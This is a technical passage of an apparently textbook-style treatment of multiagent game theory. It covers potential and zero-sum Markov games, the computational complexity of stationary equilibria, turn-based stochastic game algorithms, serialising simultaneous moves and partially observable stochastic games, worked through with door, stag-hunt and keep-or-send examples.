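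$$V_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - V_i(\pi) = \Phi(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - \Phi(\pi) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and all policies } \pi, \pi_i'.$$

With shared rewards, the potential $\Phi$ is the common value. A joint policy that maximises $\Phi$ is a Nash equilibrium, and a player who improves its own policy also raises $\Phi$. Several algorithms therefore reach a Nash equilibrium even though the players learn independently, as Jordan and Kamgarpour (2026) describe in *Independent Learning of Nash Equilibria in Partially Observable Markov Potential Games*.

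A Markov game can fail to be a potential game even if the payoff table in each state has a potential. In the one-shot door game, the intruder wants the door that the guard is not watching. If the rewards arrive one round late, in a new state that records the outcome, no action affects any reward in the state where the player takes it, so every table has a potential that is zero everywhere. But the delay does not change which door either player prefers, so the whole game still has no deterministic equilibrium. It is therefore not a potential game, because in a potential game the deterministic policies with the highest $\Phi$ always form an equilibrium. Jordan and Kamgarpour rule out such cases by requiring that each player's own part of the state evolve independently of the other players.

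A potential also does not single out the best equilibrium. Suppose two hunters each choose stag or hare. Hunting hare gives a reward of 7 whatever the other does, while hunting stag gives each hunter 10 if both do it and 0 to a lone stag hunter. Setting $\Phi = 0$ when both hunt stag gives $\Phi = -3$ when only one does and $\Phi = 4$ when neither does. The potential is therefore highest when both hunt hare and get 7, although both would get 10 from hunting stag. Stag has the higher expected reward only if the other hunter picks it more than 70 per cent of the time, and Garrido-Merchán notes that independent learners whose choices are noisy tend to end up at the safer equilibrium, where both hunt hare.

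### Opposed rewards

Two players with opposed rewards have no equilibrium selection problem. Suppose $(x, y)$ and $(x', y')$ are both equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game with value $v$. Strategy $x$ guarantees the first player at least $v$, because $y$ is the opponent's best reply to it and still leaves the first player with $v$. By the same reasoning, $y'$ holds the first player to at most $v$. So $(x, y')$ also gives the first player exactly $v$, and neither player can gain by leaving it. Each player can therefore compute an equilibrium strategy without knowing which one the opponent has chosen. The movers could not do this, because one mover's part of "both left" does not match the other's part of "both right".

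With three or more players, zero-sum rewards do not in general make a game easier to solve. Any two-player game becomes a three-player zero-sum game if we add a player who has a single action and receives minus the sum of the other two rewards. The added player does not change the other two players' incentives, so solving three-player zero-sum games is at least as hard as solving two-player general-sum games.

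One class with many players does keep some of the good properties. In a zero-sum polymatrix game, each player's reward is a sum of terms that involve only one other player at a time,

$$u_i(a) = \sum_{j \ne i} u_{ij}(a_i, a_j), \qquad \sum_i u_i(a) = 0 \text{ for every joint action } a.$$

Let $\sigma$ be a coarse correlated equilibrium, and let $x$ be the strategies in which each player chooses independently, with its action frequencies under $\sigma$. If player $i$ deviates to a fixed action, its expected reward depends only on the separate action frequencies of the other players, so it is the same against $\sigma$ as against $x$. That reward is therefore at most $u_i(\sigma)$. Summed over the players, the rewards from their best deviations from $x$ are at most $\sum_i u_i(\sigma) = 0$. But $\sum_i u_i(x) = 0$ too, and each player's best deviation gives it at least $u_i(x)$, so no player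 can gain by deviating and $x$ is a Nash equilibrium. A linear program can find $\sigma$, and the players' separate action frequencies in $\sigma$ then give a Nash equilibrium of the game.

Researchers call this equilibrium collapse. It does not restore a unique value for each player. Suppose a player in the middle can either take 1 from its left neighbour and give it to its right neighbour, or do the reverse. The middle player always nets 0, so any strategy it plays is an equilibrium, and a neighbour's payoff can be anything from $-1$ to 1.

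In a Markov game, the argument also requires that the other players' joint behaviour affect a deviator's future only through how often each of them plays each action. This holds if one player controls the transitions, but if two opponents control them together, the deviator's future can depend on how they correlate their actions. For the single-controller case, *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (Farina, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) cites efficient algorithms that rely on this collapse to find Nash equilibria of zero-sum polymatrix Markov games.

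### Mixed rewards and stationary policies

Without restrictions on the rewards, stationary equilibria still exist, by Fink and Takahashi's theorem, but value iteration may never find them. Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman gave an example with two states and a discount factor of 3/4. Player 1 alone acts in state 1, and player 2 alone acts in state 2.

| State and action | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Next state |
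|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, player 1 keeps | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| State 1, player 1 sends | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 keeps | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| State 2, player 2 sends | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If player 2 always keeps, player 1 prefers to send and collect 3 per round. If player 1 always sends, player 2 prefers to send back, because every return trip earns it another 3. But then sending earns player 1 nothing, so it keeps, and player 2 is better off keeping as well. The best responses therefore cycle, and any stationary equilibrium must randomise. Keeping forever is worth $1/(1 - 3/4) = 4$ to player 1. For sending to be equally good, state 2 must be worth 16/3 to player 1. If player 2 sends with probability $q$, that state is worth $7 - 4q$ to player 1, so $q = 5/12$. The corresponding calculation for player 2 shows that player 1 sends with probability 2/3. These probabilities form the only stationary equilibrium.

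Value iteration, in which the player to move picks its better action given the current value estimates, never settles in this game. When the estimates start at zero, player 1's choices in the first seven rounds are keep, send, send, keep, keep, keep, send. The choices can never become constant, because the values would then converge to those of a deterministic stationary equilibrium, and this game has none.

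This game has only two states and we can solve it by hand. For large games, *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* (Daskalakis, Golowich and Zhang, 2022) shows that finding even an approximate equilibrium is intractable, including a coarse correlated equilibrium. A stationary coarse correlated equilibrium assigns each state a probability distribution over joint actions, and a new joint action is drawn at every visit to the state. A player can deviate only by ignoring the draws from the start and following its own policy. The paper proves that for some constant $\varepsilon > 0$ it is PPAD-hard to find distributions under which no player gains more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, whichever state play starts in. This holds even with two players who move in turn and a discount factor of 1/2.

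Coarse correlated equilibria are easy to find in one-shot games, even where Nash equilibria are hard to find, because the only unknowns are the probabilities $\sigma(a)$ and the conditions on them are linear. In a Markov game, the value of a joint action also depends on what the players will do in later states, so the conditions contain products of unknowns from different states. In a turn-based game, only one player acts in each state, so a signal has no actions to coordinate there, and a signal drawn anew on every visit cannot link one state to another. Dropping the correlation from a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium therefore leaves a stationary Nash equilibrium. Since stationary Nash equilibria are hard to find in these games, stationary coarse correlated equilibria are too.

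The proof translates circuits into games. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026) states the source problem precisely. A generalized circuit is a network of gates that copy, scale, add, subtract or compare numbers between 0 and 1, and it may contain loops. The problem is to assign a number to every node so that each gate is correct up to a small tolerance, and this is PPAD-hard for some constant tolerance. In the game, the probability that a player picks action 1 in some state represents the number at a node.

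A gate that outputs "not $u$" could let player 2 choose, in state $w$, between a fixed reward of 1/2 and a move to state $u$, where it receives 1 if player 1 picks action 0. If player 1 picks action 1 in $u$ with probability $x$, the expected reward from moving is $1 - x$. Player 2 therefore always moves when $x < 1/2$ and never moves when $x > 1/2$, so its probability of moving is a rough negation of $x$. A full construction must also prevent whatever happens after $u$ from changing this comparison. Joining many such gates gives a game whose equilibria solve the circuit.

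Direct constructions of this kind need a number of players that grows with the circuit, as in a proof by Jin, Muthukumar and Sidford. Daskalakis and colleagues noticed that five players can share the gates if each node feeds at most two others, and they reached two players with an intricate colouring of the circuit. Hansen and Nie later found a much shorter proof. They start from Pure-Circuit, a PPAD-complete problem that Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues introduced in *Pure-Circuit* (2022). Its hard instances already divide their nodes between two sides. With rewards between 0 and 1, and totals multiplied by $1 - \gamma$ to keep them in that range, Hansen and Nie's proof shows that the equilibrium problem is PPAD-hard for every accuracy $\varepsilon$ below $(3 - 2\sqrt2)/288$, or about 0.0006.

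Even cruder approximations of Nash equilibria appear hard to compute in games with enough players. *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that, assuming PPAD-ETH, for every fixed $\varepsilon < 1$ there is a number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm finds an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium of a payoff table. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, every strategy profile is already a 1-approximate equilibrium. A payoff table is a Markov game with one state, so the result also applies to Markov games. PPAD-ETH states that a standard PPAD-complete problem of size $n$ takes time close to $2^n$. The new 3-SAT algorithms do not contradict this assumption, because its original form already allowed for the modest savings in the exponent that they achieve.

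### Whether a few gates may fail

A weaker companion to the theorem of Daskalakis and colleagues covers players who care only about their expected total reward from a given starting distribution. Such a player may behave badly in states that play rarely visits, so the corresponding gates may be wrong. For the hardness proof to work, finding an assignment must be PPAD-hard even if a small constant fraction of the gates may fail. Babichenko, Papadimitriou and Rubinstein conjectured this in 2016. The conjecture is called PCP for PPAD, after the PCP theorem, which is a similar statement for NP.

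In September 2026, OpenAI proved the conjecture in its original, stronger form, in which the reduction makes the problem only slightly longer. Panageas, Shein and colleagues refer to the proof in *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland–Zeckhauser Models* (2026) but still assume the conjecture in their theorem. Deng and colleagues also refer to the proof. *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria*, from October, still assumes the conjecture. Given the proof, the companion theorem establishes PPAD-hardness without any assumption. The proof also applies to results that start from Pure-Circuit, because Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues showed in *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) that the versions of the conjecture for generalized circuits and for Pure-Circuit are equivalent.

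### Exact equilibria and single controllers

Hansen and Nie also showed that finding an exact stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete for two players who move in turn, and that some stationary equilibrium is rational whenever the numbers in the game are. Membership in PPAD is not obvious, because the usual fixed-point map multiplies probabilities by values, and PPAD allows only adding, scaling by constants and taking maxima and minima. Hansen and Nie avoid this multiplication by removing the probabilities. When the player to move is indifferent between several actions, the other player's value can be anything between the lowest and highest value that those actions give that player. In the keep-or-send game, state 2 can be worth anything from 3 to 7 to player 1 when player 2 is indifferent. Checking that 16/3 lies in that range takes only comparisons, and the probability 5/12 can be worked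 out afterwards.

This shortcut fails with three players, because one player's mixture must give the right values to both of the players who are not moving. Hansen and Nie constructed three-player turn-based games whose only stationary equilibrium is irrational, and showed that with four players the exact problem is at least as hard as comparing sums of square roots.

All these constructions alternate control of the state between players and make coarse correlated equilibria collapse to Nash equilibria. Farina and colleagues asked whether the hardness depends on these properties. In their games, one player controls every transition, while both affect the rewards. They proved that finding an approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, two actions each and any fixed discount factor of at least 1/16. Their result for players who care only about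 total reward from a starting distribution relied on the conjecture that OpenAI has since proved.

The proof is difficult because a correlated policy has no single probability to represent a node's number, since each player has its own frequencies and these need not agree. Farina and colleagues give the second player a reward of 1 whenever its action matches the controller's, so it copies the controller when the controller is nearly certain of its action. Differences in the value of future states push the controller to be nearly certain. This construction does not remove the correlation, so the hardness does not come from policies that are effectively Nash equilibria. It does require both players to affect the rewards. If only the second player does, it can choose its best action in each state separately, which leaves the controller with an MDP.

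Farina and colleagues also found that learning algorithms can efficiently find a slightly relaxed equilibrium in their single-controller games, because only the controller's policy determines how often play visits each state. In this equilibrium, the players use one shared random seed at the start to pick a stationary policy for each of them, then follow those policies throughout. The relaxation is that the seed links the players' actions in one state to their actions in another, which fresh draws in each state cannot do.

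### What time and memory buy

If policies can depend on the round, an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium is easy to find in any Markov game written out in full. One can choose a number of rounds $H$ and work backwards from the last. At each step the next round's values are already known, so the conditions for a coarse correlated equilibrium of the current payoff table are linear again. After round $H$ the players may do anything, because discounting makes later rewards negligible. In the keep-or-send game, the players follow such a policy if they use the changing choices of value iteration in reverse order. No reward there exceeds 3, so no discounted total exceeds 12, and with $H = 40$ a player who deviates can gain at most $12 \times (3/4)^{40}$, or about 0.0001.

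This requires the players to track the round number, keep a separate table for every round, and share a random signal wherever several of them act at once. Earlier algorithms for learning such a policy in an unknown game needed a number of samples exponential in the number of players. Daskalakis and colleagues gave an algorithm that needs a number only linear in the number of players, and the players can run it separately if they share randomness.

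V-learning (2021) also avoids the joint action space. Each player keeps an estimate of the value of each state and a learning rule over its own actions, so with ten players and five actions each, a player tracks five options per state and round instead of millions of joint actions. The resulting policy is a mixture over the whole course of learning. To follow it, the players use a shared random number to select a past episode and act as they did then, and that draw limits which episodes they may select next. Their behaviour therefore depends on earlier draws as well as on the state and the round.

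Working backwards from the last round finds an equilibrium, but often not a good one. In the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, the players defect in the last round, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and by the same reasoning they defect in every round, however many there are. Gan and Majumdar (2025), in *Value-Set Iteration*, use an example of this kind to argue that finite-horizon approximations, which are harmless with one agent, can badly misrepresent games with several.

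Their algorithm keeps a set of payoff combinations for each state instead of a single value. The sets start out too large, and in each round the algorithm keeps a combination only if some recommended joint action, together with payoffs promised from the next states' current sets, produces it and gives every player a reason to obey. A player who disobeys receives the worst continuation that the sets allow. Take the prisoner's dilemma with $\gamma = 1/2$, the lowest discount factor at which the threat of permanent defection sustains cooperation. Permanent cooperation pays each player 6 in total, and the combination (6, 6) just meets these conditions. The highest starting estimate, 10 for each player, is discarded. The two players together earn at most 6 per round, so the bound on their joint total falls from 20 to 16, 14, 13 and on towards 12.

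To carry out the chosen equilibrium, the players need only remember the payoffs currently promised to them, not a plan for each of the exponentially many histories. A coordinator computes the next recommendation from these payoffs. Gan and Majumdar find a policy whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best correlated equilibrium, though players may gain up to $\delta$ by disobeying. They also show that if $\delta$ must be zero, even coming within a constant factor of the best value is NP-hard.

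The running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in $1/(\varepsilon\delta(1-\gamma))^{n+1}$. With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the latter is $10^9$ for two players and $10^{33}$ for ten. Gan and Majumdar reduce the dependence on the number of players to a polynomial in turn-based games and in games where only a constant number of players act at once. It is still open whether a running time polynomial in the number of players is enough to find a single correlated equilibrium in other Markov games with short descriptions.

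## Simultaneous and sequential moves

In a Markov game all players choose at once, while in many real situations they act one after another. The order of moves affects how they should play only through what the later mover knows, because a player cannot see choices that others have not yet made.

### Order and information in the door game

If both players of the one-shot door game choose at the same time, the intruder wins 2/3 on average. If the guard chooses first, in full view, the intruder picks the other door. The guard then loses 1 by watching left and 2 by watching right, so it watches left and the intruder wins 1. If the intruder chooses first, in full view, the guard watches the same door and the intruder wins nothing.

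In a fourth version, the guard locks itself in behind one door at noon, and the intruder arrives at midnight without knowing which one. Despite the twelve-hour gap, the intruder can still only pick a door or toss a coin between the two, so the payoff table and the value are the same as before.

| First mover | What the second mover sees | Intruder's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (simultaneous) | Nothing | 2/3 |
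| Guard | The guard's door | 1 |
| Intruder | The intruder's door | 0 |
| Either | Nothing | 2/3 |

Seeing the first mover's action gives the second mover more strategies. An intruder who sees the guard chooses among four rules instead of two doors: always left, always right, the watched door, or the unwatched door. Choosing the unwatched door earns the intruder 1 when the guard is on the left and 2 when the guard is on the right, at least as much as any other rule in either case. In a zero-sum game, these extra strategies can hurt the first mover but never help.

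In a two-player zero-sum game, either player can announce its equilibrium probabilities in advance without lowering its expected payoff. This is equivalent to von Neumann's minimax theorem, which implies that the order of moves doesn't matter if the first mover reveals only its probabilities and not the action it chooses.

The value changes gradually as a player's information about the other's move goes from none to complete. Suppose the guard chooses first and the intruder then gets a tip about the guard's door that is right with probability $r \ge 1/2$. The intruder can follow the tip, which earns $r$ on average if the guard is on the left and $2r$ if the guard is on the right, or ignore it and go right. The guard makes these options equally good by watching left with probability $2r/(1+r)$, which is also the value of the game. The value is 2/3 for a useless tip ($r = 1/2$), 0.857 at $r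 = 3/4$ and 1 for a perfect tip. If the guard instead gets the tip about the intruder, the value is $(2-2r)/(2-r)$, which falls from 2/3 at $r = 1/2$ to 0.4 at $r = 3/4$ and 0 at $r = 1$. In each case the order of moves is the same for every $r$, so the change in value comes entirely from information.

Outside zero-sum games, a first mover may want others to see its choice. In the game of chicken, a driver who visibly commits to going straight gets a payoff of 7, because the other driver then prefers to swerve. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each driver's expected payoff is only 14/3.

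### Serialising a simultaneous game

The order of moves doesn't matter when players can't see them, so every game with simultaneous moves has an equivalent version in which the players act one at a time. *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019) describes this conversion, called serialising, for factored-observation stochastic games (FOSGs), which are POSGs whose observations have a public part and private parts.

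1. Put the players in some fixed order.
2. Replace each state $w$ with a group of states, one for every possible list of choices by the players who have already moved. In each of these states only the next player acts, with the same actions as in $w$.
3. Let each choice lead with certainty to the state in which that choice joins the list and the following player acts. These steps bring no rewards, and the players learn only that a step has passed.
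4. After the last player's choice, move to a chance node, a state in which nobody acts. There the game draws the next state from $T(\cdot \mid w, a)$ for the complete joint action $a$, pays the rewards, and sends the observations that the original game would have sent.

Each player has the same information when it chooses as in the original game, so it has the same strategies, and the same strategies lead to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. Kovařík and colleagues note in their proof that it makes no difference to a player whether the opponents have already acted or are still deciding.

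If the players have $k_1, \dots, k_n$ actions in a state, serialising replaces that state with

$$1 + k_1 + k_1k_2 + \dots + k_1k_2\cdots k_n$$

states, the last term counting the chance nodes. The door game needs $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$. Ten players with five actions each need 12,207,031, of which 9,765,625 are chance nodes. When every player has at least two actions, the total is less than twice the number of joint actions. A full transition table already has a row for each joint action, so serialising lengthens the description by at most a constant factor, provided that it lists only transitions that can happen. The order of the players affects the size slightly. With one player who has 2 actions and another who has 100, starting with the first gives 203 states and starting with the second gives 301.

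A serialised Markov game is a POSG. Its new states record the choices made so far, so if it were treated as a Markov game, where every player sees the state, the second mover would see the first mover's choice. In the door game this would change the value from 2/3 to 0 or 1, depending on who goes first.

The second mistake is to discount at every step. After serialising, one round of the repeated door game takes three steps (two choices and a chance node), but the discount factor should apply once per round. Applying $\gamma = 1/2$ at every step gives a value of about 0.179 instead of 0.915. Discounting only at the chance nodes avoids this error.

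### Turn-based zero-sum games

If the players take turns and see each other's moves, the recorded choices are no secret and the game remains a Markov game. In each state of a turn-based game one player moves. For two players with opposed rewards, Shapley's stage game then has only one row or one column, and its value is a simple maximum or minimum:

$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,[R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')] & \text{if player 1 moves in } s,\\[2pt] \min_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,[R_1(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')] & \text{if player 2 moves in } s.\end{cases}$$

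As in an MDP, neither player needs to randomise, so by Shapley's argument both have optimal policies that are stationary and deterministic.

The values are also rational if the numbers in the game are. When both players fix deterministic stationary policies, the state follows a Markov chain with transition matrix $P$ and expected rewards $\bar r$, and the values solve the linear system $(I - \gamma P)V = \bar r$. This system has exactly one solution, whose numerators and denominators have polynomially many digits. Square roots like the $\sqrt{33}$ in the repeated door game cannot occur, so the link to the square-root sum problem does not apply here.

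Suppose the guard of the repeated door game takes up its post in full view in each round, before the intruder chooses. The intruder always takes the unwatched door and is never caught. The guard can only decide which prize to give up, so it always watches left, and

$$v = \min(1, 2) + \tfrac{v}{2} = 2.$$

With simultaneous moves, the value was 0.915. Hiding the guard's choice cuts the guard's loss by more than half here but by only a third in the one-shot game, because here catching the intruder also prevents all later losses.

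The standard algorithm for turn-based games is strategy iteration. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) describes the general scheme, which starts with any deterministic policy for one player, computes the values under the opponent's best response, switches to an action that improves those values, and repeats. Suppose the visible guard starts by always watching right. The intruder takes 2 in each round, for a total of 4. If the guard loses 4 over the rest of the game, watching left now would lose $1 + 4/2 = 3$, so the guard switches, and the value falls to 2. Watching right would now lose $2 + 2/2 = 3$, so no switch helps and the policy is optimal. Every switch improves the values, so the algorithm never returns to an earlier policy, but the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states.

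### How hard turn-based games are

An optimal deterministic policy for player 1 can prove that player 1 can secure at least $c$, because fixing that policy leaves player 2 with an MDP that a linear program can solve. Player 2's optimal deterministic policy can likewise prove that player 1 cannot secure $c$. This threshold problem therefore belongs to both NP and coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short proofs. If it were NP-complete, NP would equal coNP, which few complexity theorists expect.

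Anne Condon established this in 1992 for simple stochastic games. In these games a token moves along a graph, and at each vertex Max, Min or a random draw picks the next vertex. Max wins if the token reaches a target, and the value is the probability that it does. Discounted turn-based games reduce to simple stochastic games. The reduction scales all rewards to lie between 0 and 1. After each round with reward $r$, the game ends with probability $1-\gamma$, and if it ends, Max wins with probability $r$. Max's chance of winning is then $1-\gamma$ times the discounted total. In the game with the visible guard, halving the rewards makes the intruder's steady prize 1/2, so the intruder wins the new game with probability 1/2.

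*On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games* (Gurvich and Miltersen, 2008) showed that simple stochastic games are as hard as turn-based games scored by long-run average reward, whether the rewards and probabilities are written in binary or in unary, where the number 50 takes 50 symbols. In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to discounted games. A polynomial-time algorithm for any of these problems would therefore give one for all of them.

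Two-player turn-based stochastic games with a fixed discount factor $\gamma$ can be solved in strongly polynomial time. *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games* (Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick, 2010; journal version 2013) proves that strategy iteration on a game with $n$ states and $m$ actions stops after $O\bigl(\frac{m}{1-\gamma}\log\frac{n}{1-\gamma}\bigr)$ rounds. This bound does not depend on the size of the rewards, and strategy iteration finds the exact solution, whereas value iteration only approximates it. But the bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it is of no use for discount factors like $1 - 2^{-50}$, which the reduction from simple stochastic games produces.

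For decades, the best algorithms for the general problem were randomised and took time exponential in roughly the square root of the number of states. Zwick's paper from July 2026 improved the analysis of one of them. That algorithm removes a random action that the current policy does not use, solves the smaller game recursively, and checks whether the removed action would help. If so, it switches to that action and starts again from the better policy. For $n$ states and $m$ actions belonging to one player, the expected time is $e^{O(\sqrt{n \ln(m/n)})}$.

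Deterministic algorithms caught up later in 2026. *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (2026) credits Feodorov and Haslebacher with the first one to run in subexponential time. On 5 October, OpenAI presented a much faster deterministic algorithm for turn-based stochastic games with long-run average rewards. It runs in quasipolynomial time, taking $2^{O(\log^2 L)} = L^{O(\log L)}$ steps for an input of length $L$. An unreleased OpenAI model produced the manuscript, which is part of the *OpenAI Math* (2026) collection.

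The same month, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gave a quasipolynomial-time algorithm that uses almost nothing specific to games. It finds the fixed point of any map that shrinks the largest difference between the coordinates of two points. The Bellman operator of a turn-based game is such a map, with one coordinate for each state's value. The algorithm keeps a cube that contains the fixed point. In each round, for every coordinate, it moves one of the cube's two opposite faces inward by an eighth of the cube's width. To choose which faces to move, it solves two smaller problems, each with at most half of the coordinates. The answers to these problems are reliable only when the fixed point lies extremely close to a face, so the algorithm repeats the procedure many times and takes a weighted majority vote.

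Shapley's operator for simultaneous moves is also a contraction, so the same algorithm approximates the values of simultaneous-move games in quasipolynomial time, even when the discount factor is written in binary. The problem was already known to be in UEOPL, but that alone does not imply a quasipolynomial bound.

*A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) followed in late November with an algorithm that takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations for a game of size $N$ with $k$ random positions. This is polynomial for every fixed $k$, however large the rewards are. The algorithm removes a random position by replacing it with an exit that has an unknown payoff $x$. Exactly one value of $x$ is consistent with the random moves that the exit replaced. The algorithm solves the smaller game with $x$ left as a symbol. Whenever it has to compare two expressions containing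 $x$, it settles the comparison by solving the smaller game again for one trial value. Each removal therefore roughly squares the number of steps, which doubles the exponent.

With $k = 0$, the theorem gives a polynomial-time algorithm for deterministic mean-payoff games, in which two players move a token along a graph with weighted edges and care about the long-run average weight. Weeks earlier, Dorfman and Zwick (2026), in *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, had called the existence of such an algorithm a major open question. Previous work had partly explained why the problem was easy in practice. For instance, *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games* (2026) showed that a variant of strategy iteration runs in expected polynomial time once small random changes perturb the input.

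In a discounted turn-based game, each player can read off an optimal action in every state from the values, but this fails with average rewards. Suppose Max can either stay at a vertex and collect 0 per round or move to another vertex that gives a reward of 1 per round forever. Both vertices have value 1 because Max can always move later, so the values don't distinguish staying from moving, even though a player who always stays gets 0. Dorfman and Zwick proved that finding optimal strategies from the values is, up to polynomial factors, as hard as solving the game from scratch. The algorithm of Lu and colleagues now makes both tasks easy for deterministic games.

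One lemma in that paper appears to apply well beyond the problem in its title. It finds approximate fixed points of maps that never increase the largest coordinate difference between two points, in time polynomial in the number of coordinates and the number of digits required. It relies on a construction from OpenAI's strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, and it does not limit the number of random positions. Soleymani and Farina had described this task as a central open problem and noted that a polynomial-time solution would settle the complexity of simple stochastic games. Combined with known reductions, the lemma would put all the turn-based games discussed here in P and allow polynomial-time approximation of simultaneous-move values at any discount factor. Lu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion and still cite OpenAI's quasipolynomial algorithm for the general case,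 so the inference needs checking before anyone relies on it.

### One agent at a time in software

Programmers who build environments for learning agents must also decide who acts when. Many interfaces follow the POSG model, collecting an action from every agent, updating the environment once, and returning all observations and rewards together. J. K. Terry and colleagues argued against this design in their 2021 paper on PettingZoo, a Python library of multiagent environments. PettingZoo uses a model they call the agent environment cycle. One agent at a time receives an observation and the rewards it has accumulated since its last turn, then acts, and the environment updates before the next agent's turn. The environment also counts as an agent and takes a turn to make random changes, much like a chance node.

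Terry and colleagues find several faults in simultaneous-step interfaces. Strictly turn-based games fit them badly, since in chess one player has to submit a dummy action at every step. Rewards arrive as a single sum per round, which hides whose action caused which part. They consider conflicts between actions the most serious problem. If two agents step into the same square, the code needs a rule for who gets it, and because most code processes the actions in a loop, the agent first in the list may win every time. A designer who overlooks this builds a biased game, and the agents will learn to exploit the bias. They point to published environments in which this mismatch between model and code led to unexpected behaviour.

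These are good reasons to be careful with such interfaces, but they do not show that the POSG model is inadequate. A POSG's transition function has to specify what happens after every joint action, including when both agents choose the same square. It can give the square to a random agent or always to the first. The second rule also defines a valid POSG, but not the one the designer intended. Kovařík and colleagues allow states in which only some players act, and show that giving the others a dummy action yields a strategically equivalent POSG. Terry and colleagues proved that their model and POSGs are equivalent. The choice between the interfaces therefore depends on which mistakes each one makes likely.

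When agents act one at a time in a game where they are supposed to choose simultaneously, computing a fresh observation after every action can reveal the first agent's choice to the second. Terry and colleagues recommend these fresh observations as protection against conflicts that the code resolves silently. In the door game, an environment that lets the guard act first and then shows the intruder where everyone is standing has value 1 instead of 2/3. Training on it would run without errors and produce an intruder that always succeeds but has learned nothing about facing a hidden guard. Partial rewards can leak information in the same way if an agent receives them before it acts.

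PettingZoo's tool for converting simultaneous environments to sequential ones avoids the leak by storing the actions until the last agent has chosen. Until then, every agent sees only the observations from the end of the previous round. Converting a sequential environment to a simultaneous one is safe only if no agent's action affects what the others observe before the round is over. Simultaneous steps also let a program compute all the agents' choices in one batch instead of one at a time.

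A programmer can test for the leak by changing only the first agent's action and comparing what the second agent observes before it acts. If the game is meant to be simultaneous, the two observations must be identical.

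## Partially observable stochastic games

A serialised Markov game stores earlier choices in its state and hides them from the players who haven't chosen yet. A partially observable stochastic game can hide any part of the state from players, such as another player's cards or the contents of a locked room.

### Definition

A POSG is a tuple

$$(N, S, \{A_i\}_{i \in N}, T, \{R_i\}_{i \in N}, \{O_i\}_{i \in N}, Z, \gamma, b_0),$$

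where $O_i$ is the finite set of player $i$'s observations. The observation function $Z(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability that the players receive the joint observation $o = (o_1, \dots, o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$. The other elements are those of a Markov game. In each round the players choose their actions simultaneously, the state changes, and player $i$ receives only $o_i$. $Z$ describes joint observations because the players' observations may be correlated, as when two cameras film the same street in the same fog.

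A player learns the other players' actions, or even its own reward, only if its observations include them. Kovařík and colleagues give the example of a thief who steals a wallet without looking inside.

A POSG with one player is a POMDP. If every observation reveals the state and the last joint action, the POSG is a Markov game. If all players receive the same reward, it is a Dec-POMDP (decentralised POMDP). Many reinforcement learning researchers call the general model a partially observable Markov game.

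Players cannot base their actions on a state they do not see, so they use their action-observation histories. Player $i$'s history after $t$ rounds is $h_i^t = (a_i^1, o_i^1, \dots, a_i^t, o_i^t)$, and a policy $\pi_i$ gives the probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i^t)$ of each next action. If the game lasts a fixed number of rounds $H$, called the horizon, a deterministic policy is a policy tree, with an action at the root, a branch for each observation, and another action at the end of each branch. With two actions and two observations, a tree for four rounds contains $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ actions, so a player has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ possible trees. For five rounds, the player has $2^{31}$, more than two billion. The number of trees is $|A_i|^{1 + |O_i| + \dots + |O_i|^{H-1}}$ in general, which is doubly exponential in the horizon.

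### The door game with a secret

Suppose a fair coin flip determines which of the two doors is worth 2 and which is worth 1, and only the intruder knows the result. As a POSG, this game has two states, "left is better" and "right is better", and the state never changes. Only the intruder's observations reveal the state. Under the definition, players receive observations only after an action, so the game starts with a dummy round in which the actions have no effect.

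If the doors open for a single round, the intruder can earn 1 on average by always taking the better door, because the guard cannot tell which door that is and catches the intruder half the time. The intruder cannot earn more against a guard who tosses a coin, since the better door then earns $2 \times 1/2 = 1$ on average and the other only $1/2$. The value is therefore 1, compared with 2/3 when both players know which door is better.

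| Who knows which door is better | Intruder's average gain |
|---|---|
| Only the intruder | 1 |
| Neither player | 3/4 |
| Both players | 2/3 |
| Only the guard | 1/2 |

When neither player knows, each door is worth 3/2 on average, so the formula $pq/(p+q)$ gives 3/4. When only the guard knows, it always watches the better door, and an intruder choosing at random earns 1 with probability 1/2. The four games differ only in what the players observe.

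### Using the secret gives it away

Now suppose the guard and the intruder play two rounds with the same doors, and the rewards are added up. An intruder who is caught gets nothing in that round but keeps playing. After each round the guard sees which door the intruder used, but not what that door was worth. The guard must not see its own loss either, because a loss of 2 would reveal the door's value.

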